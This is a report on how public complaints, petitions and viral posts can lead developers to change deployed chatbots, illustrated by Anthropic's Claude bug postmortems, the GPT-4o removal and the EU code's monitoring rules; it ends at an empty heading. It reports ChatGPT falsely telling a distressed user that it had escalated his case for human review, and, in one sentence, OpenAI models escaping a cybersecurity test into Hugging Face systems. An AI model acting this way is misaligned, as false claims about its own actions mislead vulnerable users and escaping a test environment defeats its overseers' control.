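# Using unsolicited public reaction to adjust deployed AI models

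## What unsolicited public reaction is and how it can change a model

Unsolicited public reaction means the posts, reviews, petitions and press complaints that people make publicly about an AI model without its developer asking for them. Chatbot users, for example, post screenshots of bad answers or sign petitions to keep an old model running. Developers read some of this and occasionally change a model because of it. People disagree about what such reaction is good for, and their disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of how an online complaint could affect a model.

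Unsolicited public reaction is feedback that the developer did not ask for and that outsiders can read. Viral screenshots and petitions are clear examples. A thumbs-down is solicited and private, since the developer provides the button and only the developer sees the click. So is a survey answer, even if the company later publishes the totals. A correction that a user types in the middle of a conversation ("no, I said milligrams") is unsolicited but private. App-store reviews are harder to classify. Anyone can read them, and many people write them unprompted, but some apps repeatedly prompt users for a review, and a review written in response is solicited.

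In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 32 had some way to send feedback, most often thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Nearly all of these 32 invited complaints, but far fewer invited praise. They also built a feedback form with eBay and watched 13 eBay users try it. Some of those who had to report something serious, such as a harmful answer, ignored the thumbs and looked for a reporting option or customer support. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some serious complaints could end up on social media because users do not think the thumbs are the right place for them.

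Naturally occurring feedback is researchers' term for the corrections, thanks and complaints that people type to a model during a conversation. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) describes a way to mine it. One language model finds these remarks in real conversations and sorts them by kind, such as a repeated request or an error that the user points out, with or without the correction. A second model then removes feedback that applies only to the person who wrote it. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan has corrected the model, but the next person who asks for one may well not want it vegan. A public complaint needs the same sorting before anyone acts on it, and a screenshot often shows only part of the conversation.

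Drug regulators, who have long experience with volunteered reports, define unsolicited reports differently. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), in effect since March 2026, classes a report as spontaneous if a patient or clinician sends it in and it did not come from planned data collection. If a drug company finds a side effect through planned monitoring of social media, the report is therefore solicited, even though nobody asked the patient about it. If an employee comes across the same post while looking for something else, the report is spontaneous. A company that plans its monitoring influences what it finds by choosing the platforms and the weeks, and it must document those choices under the guideline. For AI models, it is more useful to ask what prompted the person to write, so this report treats a volunteered post as unsolicited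 however the developer found it.

Posts also fit badly into the usual division of feedback in computing between explicit and implicit. *Feedback by Design* (2026) separates explicit feedback, such as ratings and corrections, from implicit feedback, which a system infers from clicks, skips and time spent. Microsoft's *Pattern 15D*, design guidance on public ratings, uses "explicit" only for information that the user intends to help improve the system. The person who posted a viral screenshot may instead have wanted to warn other people or make them laugh.

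### How developers update a chatbot

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in some detail how the company trains its models. Training starts with a base model, which has learned from a very large body of text how text tends to continue. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, first through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good answers from people and other models. In reinforcement learning, the model then writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave. The relative weight of the signals matters because a new one can weaken the influence of the others. For example,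 a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks probably helped make ChatGPT sycophantic in April 2025.

A candidate model then goes through offline tests, which are fixed sets of questions that the company runs without users. Experienced staff chat with it to see whether it feels right, and safety tests can block the release. Next, a small number of users get the new version in a comparative trial (an A/B test), and the company looks at their ratings, which answers they prefer and how they use the model. If the update goes out to everyone and turns out badly, the company can restore the earlier version (a rollback). In the year from May 2024, OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT.

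A trained model receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that changing the system prompt can alter a model's behaviour quickly, without a full update.

### From a post to a change

In an invented example, a user posts "it refuses to discuss my medication" with a screenshot of a chatbot declining to say whether a common painkiller is safe to take with a prescribed blood thinner. Thousands of people share the post.

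The company first has to find out whether anything has changed, which it may not have. In late 2025, posts on Facebook and Instagram announced that ChatGPT could no longer answer medical or legal questions, and many of them, according to Fact Crescendo's *ChatGPT Did Not Stop Giving Health or Legal Advice* (2025), cited screenshots of "blocked queries". OpenAI's head of health AI denied it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* found no recent change to the handling of sensitive topics in the company's log of policy changes. Staff would have to put the blood-thinner question to both the current model and the previous one many times, because a chatbot's answers vary between attempts.

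If the refusal is real, the quickest repair is to add a sentence to the system prompt, such as "answer general questions about prescribed medicines and their interactions". The team that runs the product can write it, and it can take effect within hours. In April 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's prompt late on the same Sunday it concluded that the model was misbehaving. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the published prompts of two successive Anthropic models and found a new line against the words "genuinely" and "honestly", a common complaint about Claude's style. The same prompt had gained a paragraph under which Claude declines to give dosing instructions for illegal drugs. If the prompt also had a sentence about medication, the model would have to tell a patient from a recreational user in each conversation.

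Deleting the sentence undoes the edit, but noticing that it needs deleting is harder because it affects every conversation at once. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction, added to the company's programming tool on 16 April 2026, to keep the model's text between steps to 25 words or fewer. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one measure, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April. The company now runs a broad suite of tests on every change to that tool's prompt.

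A rollback has wider effects, because users lose the new version's improvements along with its faults, and the decision belongs with whoever approves releases. OpenAI took about 24 hours to carry out a rollback in April 2025, but deciding on one can take much longer. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort that Claude Code spends on reasoning. Boris Cherny, who leads the product, said the change was a response to feedback that the tool used too many tokens, the units of text by which providers meter use (Fortune, 2026). Other users then found the tool less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old setting on 7 April in response to their feedback. A company can reverse a rollback by releasing the newer version again, preferably after fixing it. For the medication complaint, a rollback helps only if the refusals began with a recent update, because if the model has always refused,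 earlier versions will refuse too.

Staff can also turn the complaint into a test. They write a few hundred questions about medicines, ideally with a pharmacist, and include some that the model should decline, because otherwise a model that answers everything would score best. Drafting the questions might take days or weeks. The test can affect only the next release, and only if management lets a bad score stop a launch. It is easy to drop later, and dropping it doesn't change the current model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) reports results from a similar test, built from conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. On that test, the new model made 22.5% fewer false statements than earlier models when it could search the web, and 9.6% fewer when it could not. Those flags were private, but a company could build a test from a public screenshot in the same way.

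The developer can also revise the document that describes how the model should behave, if it has one. The document helps settle whether the refusal is a fault at all. If it already tells the model to give general information about medicines, the training has failed and the text can stay as it is. If it is vague, the developer can add a worked example with a good and a bad answer to the blood-thinner question. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that any employee may propose such a change and that a broad group from across the company approves it. It lists public feedback among the regular causes of revision. OpenAI tries to write the text up to three months ahead of what its models do, and admits that training may lag behind. Its *Model Release Notes* record revisions in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, so a proposal may wait weeks or many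 months. The developer can remove the new wording at the next revision, but any model already trained on it keeps what it learned.

Changing the training is slower and requires agreement from the researchers who run post-training. For the medication complaint, they could fine-tune the model on good answers to questions about medicines, or change a reward signal so that needless refusals score badly. The closest real case is from March 2026, when OpenAI released a new model in response to feedback about needless refusals and preachy caveats in GPT-5.2 Instant. The older model's reply to a request for help with trajectory calculations for long-distance archery began with what it would not do. The newer model replied by agreeing to help and requesting the arrow's weight. OpenAI had already used the quicker route in January, when it edited the older model's prompt to make it more conversational.

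A correction made through training is also the most likely to affect behavior it wasn't meant to change. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how users complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. The resulting check on the model's verbal tics found a 175% rise in the word "goblin". Months later the company traced the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of the word. The reward had applied only to that personality, but the habit had spread beyond it. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and the company had to suppress the habit in Codex, its coding tool, by adding a line to the prompt. A reward for frankness about medicines could spread the same way, for instance to questions about overdoses, and undoing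 it would mean more training or a return to an older model.

The slowest route is through training data, and it requires no decision about the complaint. Developers gather text from the web to train their next base models, and the post may be in it. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* gives 30 April 2026 as the end of that model's knowledge, and OpenAI released the model in September. The gap was shorter for Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data ran to June 2026. Anthropic's *Release notes* date its launch to 1 September. A post written after the cutoff can only reach a later model this way. The poster also can't control what a model learns from the post. Thousands of copies of "it refuses to discuss my medication" might teach a model that users resent such refusals, or that refusing is what chatbots do. Deleting the post does not undo what a model has already learned from it, though the developer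 can filter it out of the next collection. Live web search can let a post affect a model's answers without waiting for training. In July 2025 xAI's Grok 4, asked for its surname, searched the web and picked up a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) quoted xAI's explanation, in which the company said that it had adjusted the prompts.

### Where opinions divide

People disagree about which of these routes public reaction should take. One view is that it can justify starting an investigation but shouldn't decide how the model behaves. Another is that the model should change in the direction the public pushes for. A third is that public reaction is a poor substitute for surveying a properly chosen sample of people.

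People who hold these views disagree about whom the posts represent, since people who post may differ from those who don't. They also disagree about how easily someone could fake a wave of protest and how well a developer could detect it. Some doubt that public praise and protest are a good guide to what serves people. Whether a developer can train a model on such material without making the model worse is partly a technical question, and there is experimental evidence on it. Another question is what developers may collect from people who were talking to each other and never agreed to help.

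## The case for using public complaints as an alarm

Some people value public reaction mainly as a warning. A popular chatbot meets more situations in a day than any set of tests covers, so its users will run into faults that the developer missed. If many of them complain at once, the developer should investigate. It should then decide what to change based on its own evidence and its stated principles for the model, even if the complainers wanted something else. Anthropic came close to this position in September 2025, after three bugs had made its Claude models worse for several weeks. It wrote in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) that tests and monitoring are important but that "we also need continuous signal from users".

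A test can easily miss a small fault. Suppose a fault spoils 0.8% of a model's answers, and the developer's main test has 1,000 questions, of which the model normally gets about 80% right. The fault lowers the expected score by less than one percentage point. Chance alone can move the score by about 1.3 points (one standard deviation), so nobody looking at the score would notice the fault. But if the same model answers a million requests a day, 8,000 of those answers are bad, and a few of the people who get them will post about it.

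In the medication example, the company would have to respond to the posts by checking whether its model refuses too much. It would then decide whether the model should answer by using the test questions written with a pharmacist and its document about how the model should behave, rather than the posts.

### Three bugs in 2025

In August 2025, Claude users began to report worse answers. By the end of the month, according to The Decoder, developers were sharing examples on Reddit, X and YouTube, and some suspected Anthropic of throttling the models or quietly swapping them. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand. It found three bugs in the systems that run the models.

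One was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers greatly increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a person whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some users kept getting bad responses while others had no trouble.

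On 25 August, a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips introduced a different fault. The model occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers. This affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week. At about the same time, new code for choosing the next token exposed an old fault in a compiler, the software that translates a model's calculations into instructions for a chip. This fault sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic's published percentages cover only the routing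 error.

Anthropic's tests did not pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still finishes the task. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, particularly those users had not submitted as feedback. The complaints seemed to contradict each other because each bug caused different symptoms and occurred at different rates on different platforms. Negative reports jumped on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but Anthropic had no clear way to connect online complaints with recent changes to its systems. On 9 September, Anthropic thanked users in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), for "detailed community reports" that had helped it isolate two of the bugs.

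This is good evidence for the alarm view. The users were right that Claude had got worse, but the popular explanation, deliberate throttling, was wrong. Buying more computing power in response to that theory would have fixed none of the bugs. But the episode can also be read as users catching bugs that ordinary engineering should have caught. The programmer Mike Hearn, quoted by InfoQ, was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. A developer that relies on complaints to find such bugs is leaving part of its testing to its customers.

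### Three changes in 2026

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, run continuously on the systems that customers use. Seven months later, it was again explaining a decline that users had noticed first. Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code in March and April 2026 to three changes. It lowered the reasoning effort on 4 March, introduced a bug on 26 March that it fixed on 10 April, and added a 25-word limit on 16 April.

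Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation, so it can refer to its reasons for a particular edit. Anthropic wanted to make it cheaper to resume a session after a break of more than an hour, so it planned to clear the old reasoning once, when the user returned. A coding mistake made the tool keep clearing it at every later turn. Claude continued working with less and less record of its reasons, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The bug also prevented the system from reusing text it had already processed, which Anthropic believes explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast.

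Anthropic began looking into the reports in early March, but at first found them hard to tell from normal variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its employees' own use of Claude Code reproduced the problems. The reasoning bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of software test. It appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff: an internal trial of how the servers queue messages, and a change to how Claude Code displays reasoning. Employees were also often using test versions of Claude Code, and Anthropic has since said that more of them will use the exact public version. Finding the cause took more than a week. The API, which lets other firms' software call the model directly, was unaffected, so an outside researcher who tested Claude that way would not have found the problems.

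Anthropic said the repairs were possible because some people used the tool's feedback command and others posted specific, reproducible examples online. Feedback sent through the command was private and solicited, so public complaints deserve only part of the credit, and Anthropic did not say how much.

The best-known public report was an analysis on the code-sharing site GitHub, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports her finding that Claude used to read several files before changing anything, but had begun to edit first and make more mistakes. She linked this to shallower reasoning. Boris Cherny of Anthropic replied that she had probably misread some of the data, because the company had hidden the full reasoning from view without reducing it. Anthropic's later account partly supports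 her, since a lower effort setting does make the model think less. But the decline she measured began in late February, before any of the three changes. Her analysis was a good reason to investigate, but it would have been a poor guide to what to fix without other evidence.

The effort setting also shows the risk of answering some users' complaints with a change for everyone. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with effort set to high, and some users complained that it occasionally thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort was only slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks, so Anthropic made it the default. When users objected, Anthropic added notices and a selector to remind them that they could raise the setting. Most stayed on medium, and after more complaints the company reversed the change. The original complaints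 were about rare, very long delays, so a fix aimed only at those might have avoided changing the default for the majority, who had not complained.

This history is also a problem for the alarm view. Anthropic consulted its own evidence before lowering the default, and that evidence favoured the change. A developer may later choose a remedy using the same tests that failed to detect the fault. The best reply is that a wave of complaints should also make the developer doubt its tests. Anthropic found the harm done by the word limit only after it widened its tests in April.

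The developer also decides whether to admit that the alarm has gone off. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open and said it had fully documented the causes. Dave Kennedy runs the security firm TrustedSec, and his team had measured a 47% fall in Claude's code quality. He welcomed the explanation but called the month's wait "crummy". Anthropic had been investigating for most of that time, but customers who don't know about an investigation can't decide whether to check their code more carefully or switch tools for a while.

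### From posts to an alarm

A developer that wants to use posts as an alarm has to count them consistently. It first chooses platforms and search terms and keeps them fixed. Otherwise, the count may rise only because someone improved the search. It then removes duplicates, so a screenshot shared by 5,000 people counts as one report, while 50 people who each post their own screenshot count as 50.

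The next step is classification, which separates complaints about the model's behaviour from jokes, news stories and complaints about the price. Researchers have studied this step for years with app-store reviews. Maalej and Nabil (2015), in *Bug Report, Feature Request, or Simply Praise?*, trained programs to recognise bug reports, feature requests, descriptions of user experience and bare ratings. When the programs used a review's text together with details such as its star rating, 70% to 95% of the reviews they gave a label deserved it (precision), and 80% to 90% of the reviews that deserved a label got it (recall). At the lower ends, three in ten of the "bug reports" are something else, and the program misses one real bug report in five. Today's language models can probably do better, though no classifier will be able to sort a post as vague as "Claude is useless today".

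The remaining complaints then need grouping by symptom, such as foreign characters in the answer or forgotten instructions. Grouping makes it easier to notice a rise in complaints about a normally rare symptom. It works less well when one bug has several symptoms. Complaints about the reasoning bug of 2026, for example, would have fallen into at least two groups, forgetfulness and usage limits.

After that, staff try to tie each group to a model version, a product and a date. In 2025 this could have narrowed the search considerably. The routing error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so comparing complaints by platform would have pointed to Anthropic's own servers. But posts often leave out such details, and few people would think to mention that they had been away from the keyboard for an hour.

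Last, the developer compares the count with the usual rate. Suppose 40 complaints a day is normal and a fault adds 10. If people complain independently and at a steady average rate, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, so the standard deviation is the square root of 40, or about 6.3. Ten extra complaints put the count only 1.6 standard deviations above normal, and chance alone produces a day that bad about once every two weeks. Over seven days, the developer expects 280 complaints, with a standard deviation of 16.7, and gets 70 more. That is 4.2 standard deviations above normal, which chance would almost never produce.

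People do not complain independently, though. They see other people's posts and add their own, or they read a news story and remember a bad answer from the week before. If such bursts make the variance four times the mean, the standard deviation doubles, and the same seven days of extra complaints come to only 2.1 standard deviations. Chance would then produce a week like that about once a year for any one symptom, so a team watching 50 symptoms would get a false alarm nearly every week.

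After *n* days, the excess in standard deviations is 10*n*/√(40*nk*), where *k* is the ratio of the variance to the mean. The signal grows with the number of days, while the noise grows only with its square root. If *k* is 4, the developer needs 28 days to reach 4.2 standard deviations, compared with seven days if *k* is 1. The delay may be longer if one burst lasts several days, because the formula treats the days as independent.

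Misclassification weakens the signal further. With a recall of 80% and a precision of 70%, the program finds 32 of the usual 40 daily complaints and wrongly counts about 14 other posts, for a normal count of about 46. It finds eight of the ten new complaints. The excess over seven days falls from 4.2 to 3.1 standard deviations without bursts, and from 2.1 to 1.6 with them. Grouping complaints by symptom can more than make up for this loss if the fault has one distinctive symptom. If only four of the usual 40 complaints concern strange characters but all ten new ones do, the excess in that group is five standard deviations on the first day, or 2.5 with bursts.

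The usual rate of complaints also depends on how many people use the product. Claude was gaining users quickly in early 2026, so complaints would probably have risen even if Anthropic had changed nothing. A developer can correct for this by counting complaints per million conversations, but outsiders can't calculate that figure.

An alarm only shows the developer where to look. Staff still have to reproduce the fault, and the most useful posts for this include the exact prompt, the full answer and the time. One such post may be more useful than a hundred complaints that the model has become stupid.

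### False alarms and missed faults

The complaints about a "lazy" GPT-4 in late 2023 show that it can be hard to tell whether an alarm was false. ChatGPT users reported that the model had started returning half-finished code and telling them to write the rest themselves. In December, OpenAI replied on X that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that any laziness was unintentional. Some users wondered whether the model had learned from its training data that people do less work in December. The developer Rob Lynch tested this by telling GPT-4 Turbo that it was either May or December, and got answers averaging 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December. Ian Arawjo, a researcher, repeated the test and found no reliable difference.

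The date when complaints rise is only a rough guide to when a fault began. OpenAI said that a model might do worse on only some prompts, and that customers and staff might take a long time to notice. In January 2024 it released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo intended to be less lazy. The complaints may well have described a real fault that was several weeks old, with the December theory added later. Anyone who looked only for a change in the week of the complaints would have missed such a fault.

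Other alarms are easier to dismiss, such as the late-2025 rumour that ChatGPT had stopped giving medical advice. Nobody knows how often public alarms are false. Companies have a reason to explain themselves when complaints are right, as Anthropic did twice, but little reason to publish an investigation that found nothing. The famous cases therefore probably make public complaints look more reliable than they are.

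A developer that receives no complaints has learned very little about whether its model is working well. The 2025 routing error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests for 24 days before complaints rose sharply. People may also not complain about a fault they enjoy, such as the flattery that led to OpenAI's rollback in April 2025, and those who post may differ from those who don't.

Drug regulators have tried to use social media in the same way, with discouraging results. WEB-RADR, a European research project, examined whether posts could reveal unknown side effects. In one of its studies, Caster and colleagues (2018) gathered millions of Twitter and Facebook posts about 75 drugs from 2012 to 2015. They used standard statistical methods to find drugs and symptoms that appeared together more often than expected. Then they checked the results against two lists of side effects that experts had already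 confirmed, one with 200 entries and the other with 62.

Their main measure was the probability that the method would rank a real side effect above a false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The posts scored between 0.47 and 0.53. For the longer list, reports in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects, scored between 0.64 and 0.69. At best, the posts gave early warning of 16% of the side effects on that list, and VigiBase gave early warning of 33%. The researchers advised against broad monitoring of social media for side effects, but saw some promise in narrower areas such as drug misuse and medicine use in pregnancy.

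AI developers have two advantages over drug companies in using public complaints. A user can usually see a bad answer at once, while a patient may not connect a rash with a tablet. The developer can also rerun the same prompt and compare versions. The WEB-RADR results therefore probably understate how well public posts can reveal sudden faults in AI models, like the bugs at Anthropic. They may be a more accurate guide for slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, which users may not notice or may not blame on the chatbot. VigiBase's better scores suggest that a dedicated reporting channel, where someone asks the right questions, can be more useful than a large volume of posts.

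### Why some people complain in public

Allan Brooks first tried to report ChatGPT's behaviour privately. In May 2025, over several weeks of conversation, it persuaded him that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of the transcripts with Brooks's permission. When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. It answered that it would "escalate this conversation internally". When he asked whether that was true, it said it had flagged the conversation both automatically and by hand. Some hours later he asked about his report, and it said the case was awaiting human review as a serious incident.

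The model had made all of this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot send a conversation for human review and cannot see whether any automatic system has flagged it. Adler describes another distressed user, who died in April 2025. He had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, described the psychological effect on him, warned that others might be harmed more, and offered the full transcripts. After an automated exchange, support advised him on how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and manage its memory. He replied that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for the safety or legal team. Support then explained that models can be wrong and encouraged him to use the thumbs-down button. He sent more detail, with excerpts, and again got no sign that anyone who could change the model had read it.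 His story reached the public through a profile in The New York Times.

One man's experience cannot show how often private reports fail, but it does give a reason other than wanting attention to complain in public. Someone in Brooks's position may reasonably conclude that only a journalist or a widely shared post will get the developer to look. Some public complaints are therefore private reports that the company has already mishandled, and these may be more serious than a developer would assume from their number. The easiest improvement would be for the model to tell users that it cannot forward complaints and where they can send them. Adler recommends that developers regularly test whether it does.

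### What the European code requires

In the European Union, using public posts as an alarm is now partly a formal commitment. Developers can voluntarily follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, covers only models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, a newsletter, reports that 29 organisations had signed the code as a whole by February 2026, but that Meta and the Chinese developers had not.

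Measure 3.5 commits signatories to post-market monitoring, which means tracking how a model behaves and how people use it after release. Its examples of suitable methods include collecting user feedback, providing anonymous reporting channels, and monitoring public forums and social media "for patterns of use". Signatories must take these examples into account but do not have to adopt them all. The wording about social media fits a search for criminals exchanging tips at least as well as a search for complaints.

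Measure 9.1 is firmer. It commits signatories to look beyond their own channels to keep track of serious incidents, using sources such as social media posts, press and police reports, academic research and incident databases. They must also make it easier for users and others to report incidents by telling them about any direct reporting channels, which is close to what Brooks needed.

When a signatory learns that its model was involved in a serious incident, it must send a first report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to physical or mental health. The root-cause analysis can follow later. Because the deadline is counted from when the company learns of its model's involvement, a company with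 no duty to check outside sources could delay its report by not checking them.

Most public complaints fall well outside these rules. When a coding tool forgets its earlier reasoning, that is a nuisance, and it would count as a serious incident only if the resulting bad code led to something like a major breach. Severe psychological harm of the kind Brooks described could qualify, depending on how the AI Office interprets "serious".

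The AI Office has given little sign yet of how it will apply the social media provisions. At a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, it explained how analysing the use of a released model can support post-market monitoring, according to CADE's summary, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. They include fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to developers to 24 August. The Office also opened a complaint tool that any person or company can use to report a suspected breach, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service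 Yicai. Someone ignored by a developer's support team can therefore now go to a regulator if their complaint concerns a breach of the law.

The incident that has drawn the most official attention began in a company's own testing, not with ordinary users. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an in-house test of their cybersecurity skills and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this publicly and to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the law required a report in this case but may not require one for similar incidents in future. In November, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and how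 the companies changed their safety practices afterwards. Uuk lists no question about how the companies watch for public complaints.

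## The case for letting public reaction guide the model

On the alarm view, a complaint can start an investigation, but the people who complained have no say in the developer's response. On a stronger view, they should have some influence over it. A writer who has spent a year learning to get good drafts from one model loses much of that skill when the company withdraws the model. The company encouraged the habit and earned money from it, so it ought to take the loss into account, even if its terms of service allow it to change the model whenever it likes. Users may also know about losses that the company's tests don't measure. If the company offers them no real way to object, public protest may be their only option.

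This gives protesters a claim to have their interests weighed, but not a right to decide. How strong that claim is depends on what they are asking for.

### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation's product gets worse, people can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). When people exit, the company can tell from falling sales that something is wrong, but not what. Voice can be more informative, but it takes effort and the company can ignore it. Loyal customers are slower to leave and more likely to complain first.

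Canceling a ChatGPT subscription does little to help someone who misses a particular model. No rival can supply that model if OpenAI owns its weights, the numbers that make it work. Wu (2026) argues in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that the models rivals do offer are a real alternative only if people can carry their established ways of working over to them.

A company's feedback buttons may give the public only a limited voice. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) examined ChatGPT's buttons, which let users rate an answer with a thumb, compare it with a second attempt or type a comment. Users could not revise a rating later, and people who didn't use ChatGPT could not give one. Cooper and Zafiroglu conclude that the design encourages brief individual ratings and discourages group feedback and discussion among users.

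They also surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of these, 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, but only 29% had written a comment. Those who had commented mostly wanted to improve the system, and raising a social or ethical concern was the least common of the listed motives. Only 11% of them had heard back from OpenAI. The sample was young, mostly male and unusually familiar with AI, so it does not represent ChatGPT's users. The survey also can't show that the buttons caused the focus on performance, since people may care more about wrong answers than about social or ethical concerns. The design of the buttons is better evidence, because a thumb rates only one answer and gives users no way to object to the removal of a whole model.

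### GPT-4o's removal and return

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, by Wu's count. On 7 August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5, and during the launch demonstration it prompted GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. Willison (2025) noted that accounts lost the older models as soon as they received GPT-5, with no transition period, and that old conversations reopened in the new model.

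Complaints filled ChatGPT's Reddit forum almost immediately. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users whose work routines had broken and others who felt bereaved. One user wrote, in a post that received 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. On X, people protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that the company would watch usage to decide how long to support it. By 12 August all paying users had it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement. He also said that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on in their work had been a mistake.

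Later in August, OpenAI also announced that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" in response to feedback that it had felt too formal. Users would see small touches such as "Good question" or "Great start", according to The Independent's *ChatGPT will now compliment you after users rebelled*. OpenAI said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Within a few weeks, public complaints had led OpenAI to restore an old model for users who wanted it and to change the new one for everyone.

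### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers the protest's first peak, from 6 to 14 August 2025. It examines every public English post on X with the hashtag in that period, 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read all the posts and checked each one against ten categories. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described practical dependence on it, for example in a creative business. About 6% did both. Nearly six in ten fitted none of the categories, so most posts were not about losing a friend.

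Users were often attached to this particular model. One wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Drawing on Hirschman, Lai argues that people who believe a companion exists only inside one model cannot take it to another company, so they can only pressure the company that runs it.

Lai also asked why private disappointment had turned into a protest about rights. A program compared each post with lists of phrases and scored how strongly it described a loss of choice. Among posts that mentioned such a loss, 27.7% also used the language of rights, such as consent or a say in decisions, compared with 14.9% of the rest. Loss of choice was not clearly linked to the language of grief or betrayal. The link with rights was strongest in posts with words like "forced" or "imposed", where 16 out of 31 used the language of rights.

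Sixteen posts are not many, and the whole comparison has other weaknesses. Complaining that a company took away a choice is close to claiming a right to choose, so some of the link may come from how Lai defined the two categories. The ten busiest accounts wrote 28% of the posts, but the calculation treats every post as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The phrase lists also missed many mentions of lost choice that human readers had found. The study covers nine days of posts under one hashtag on one platform, and its 381 accounts can hardly represent all of ChatGPT's users. It still gives some reason to think that people objected to having the change forced on them, as well as to the new model's quality.

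### What happened in 2026

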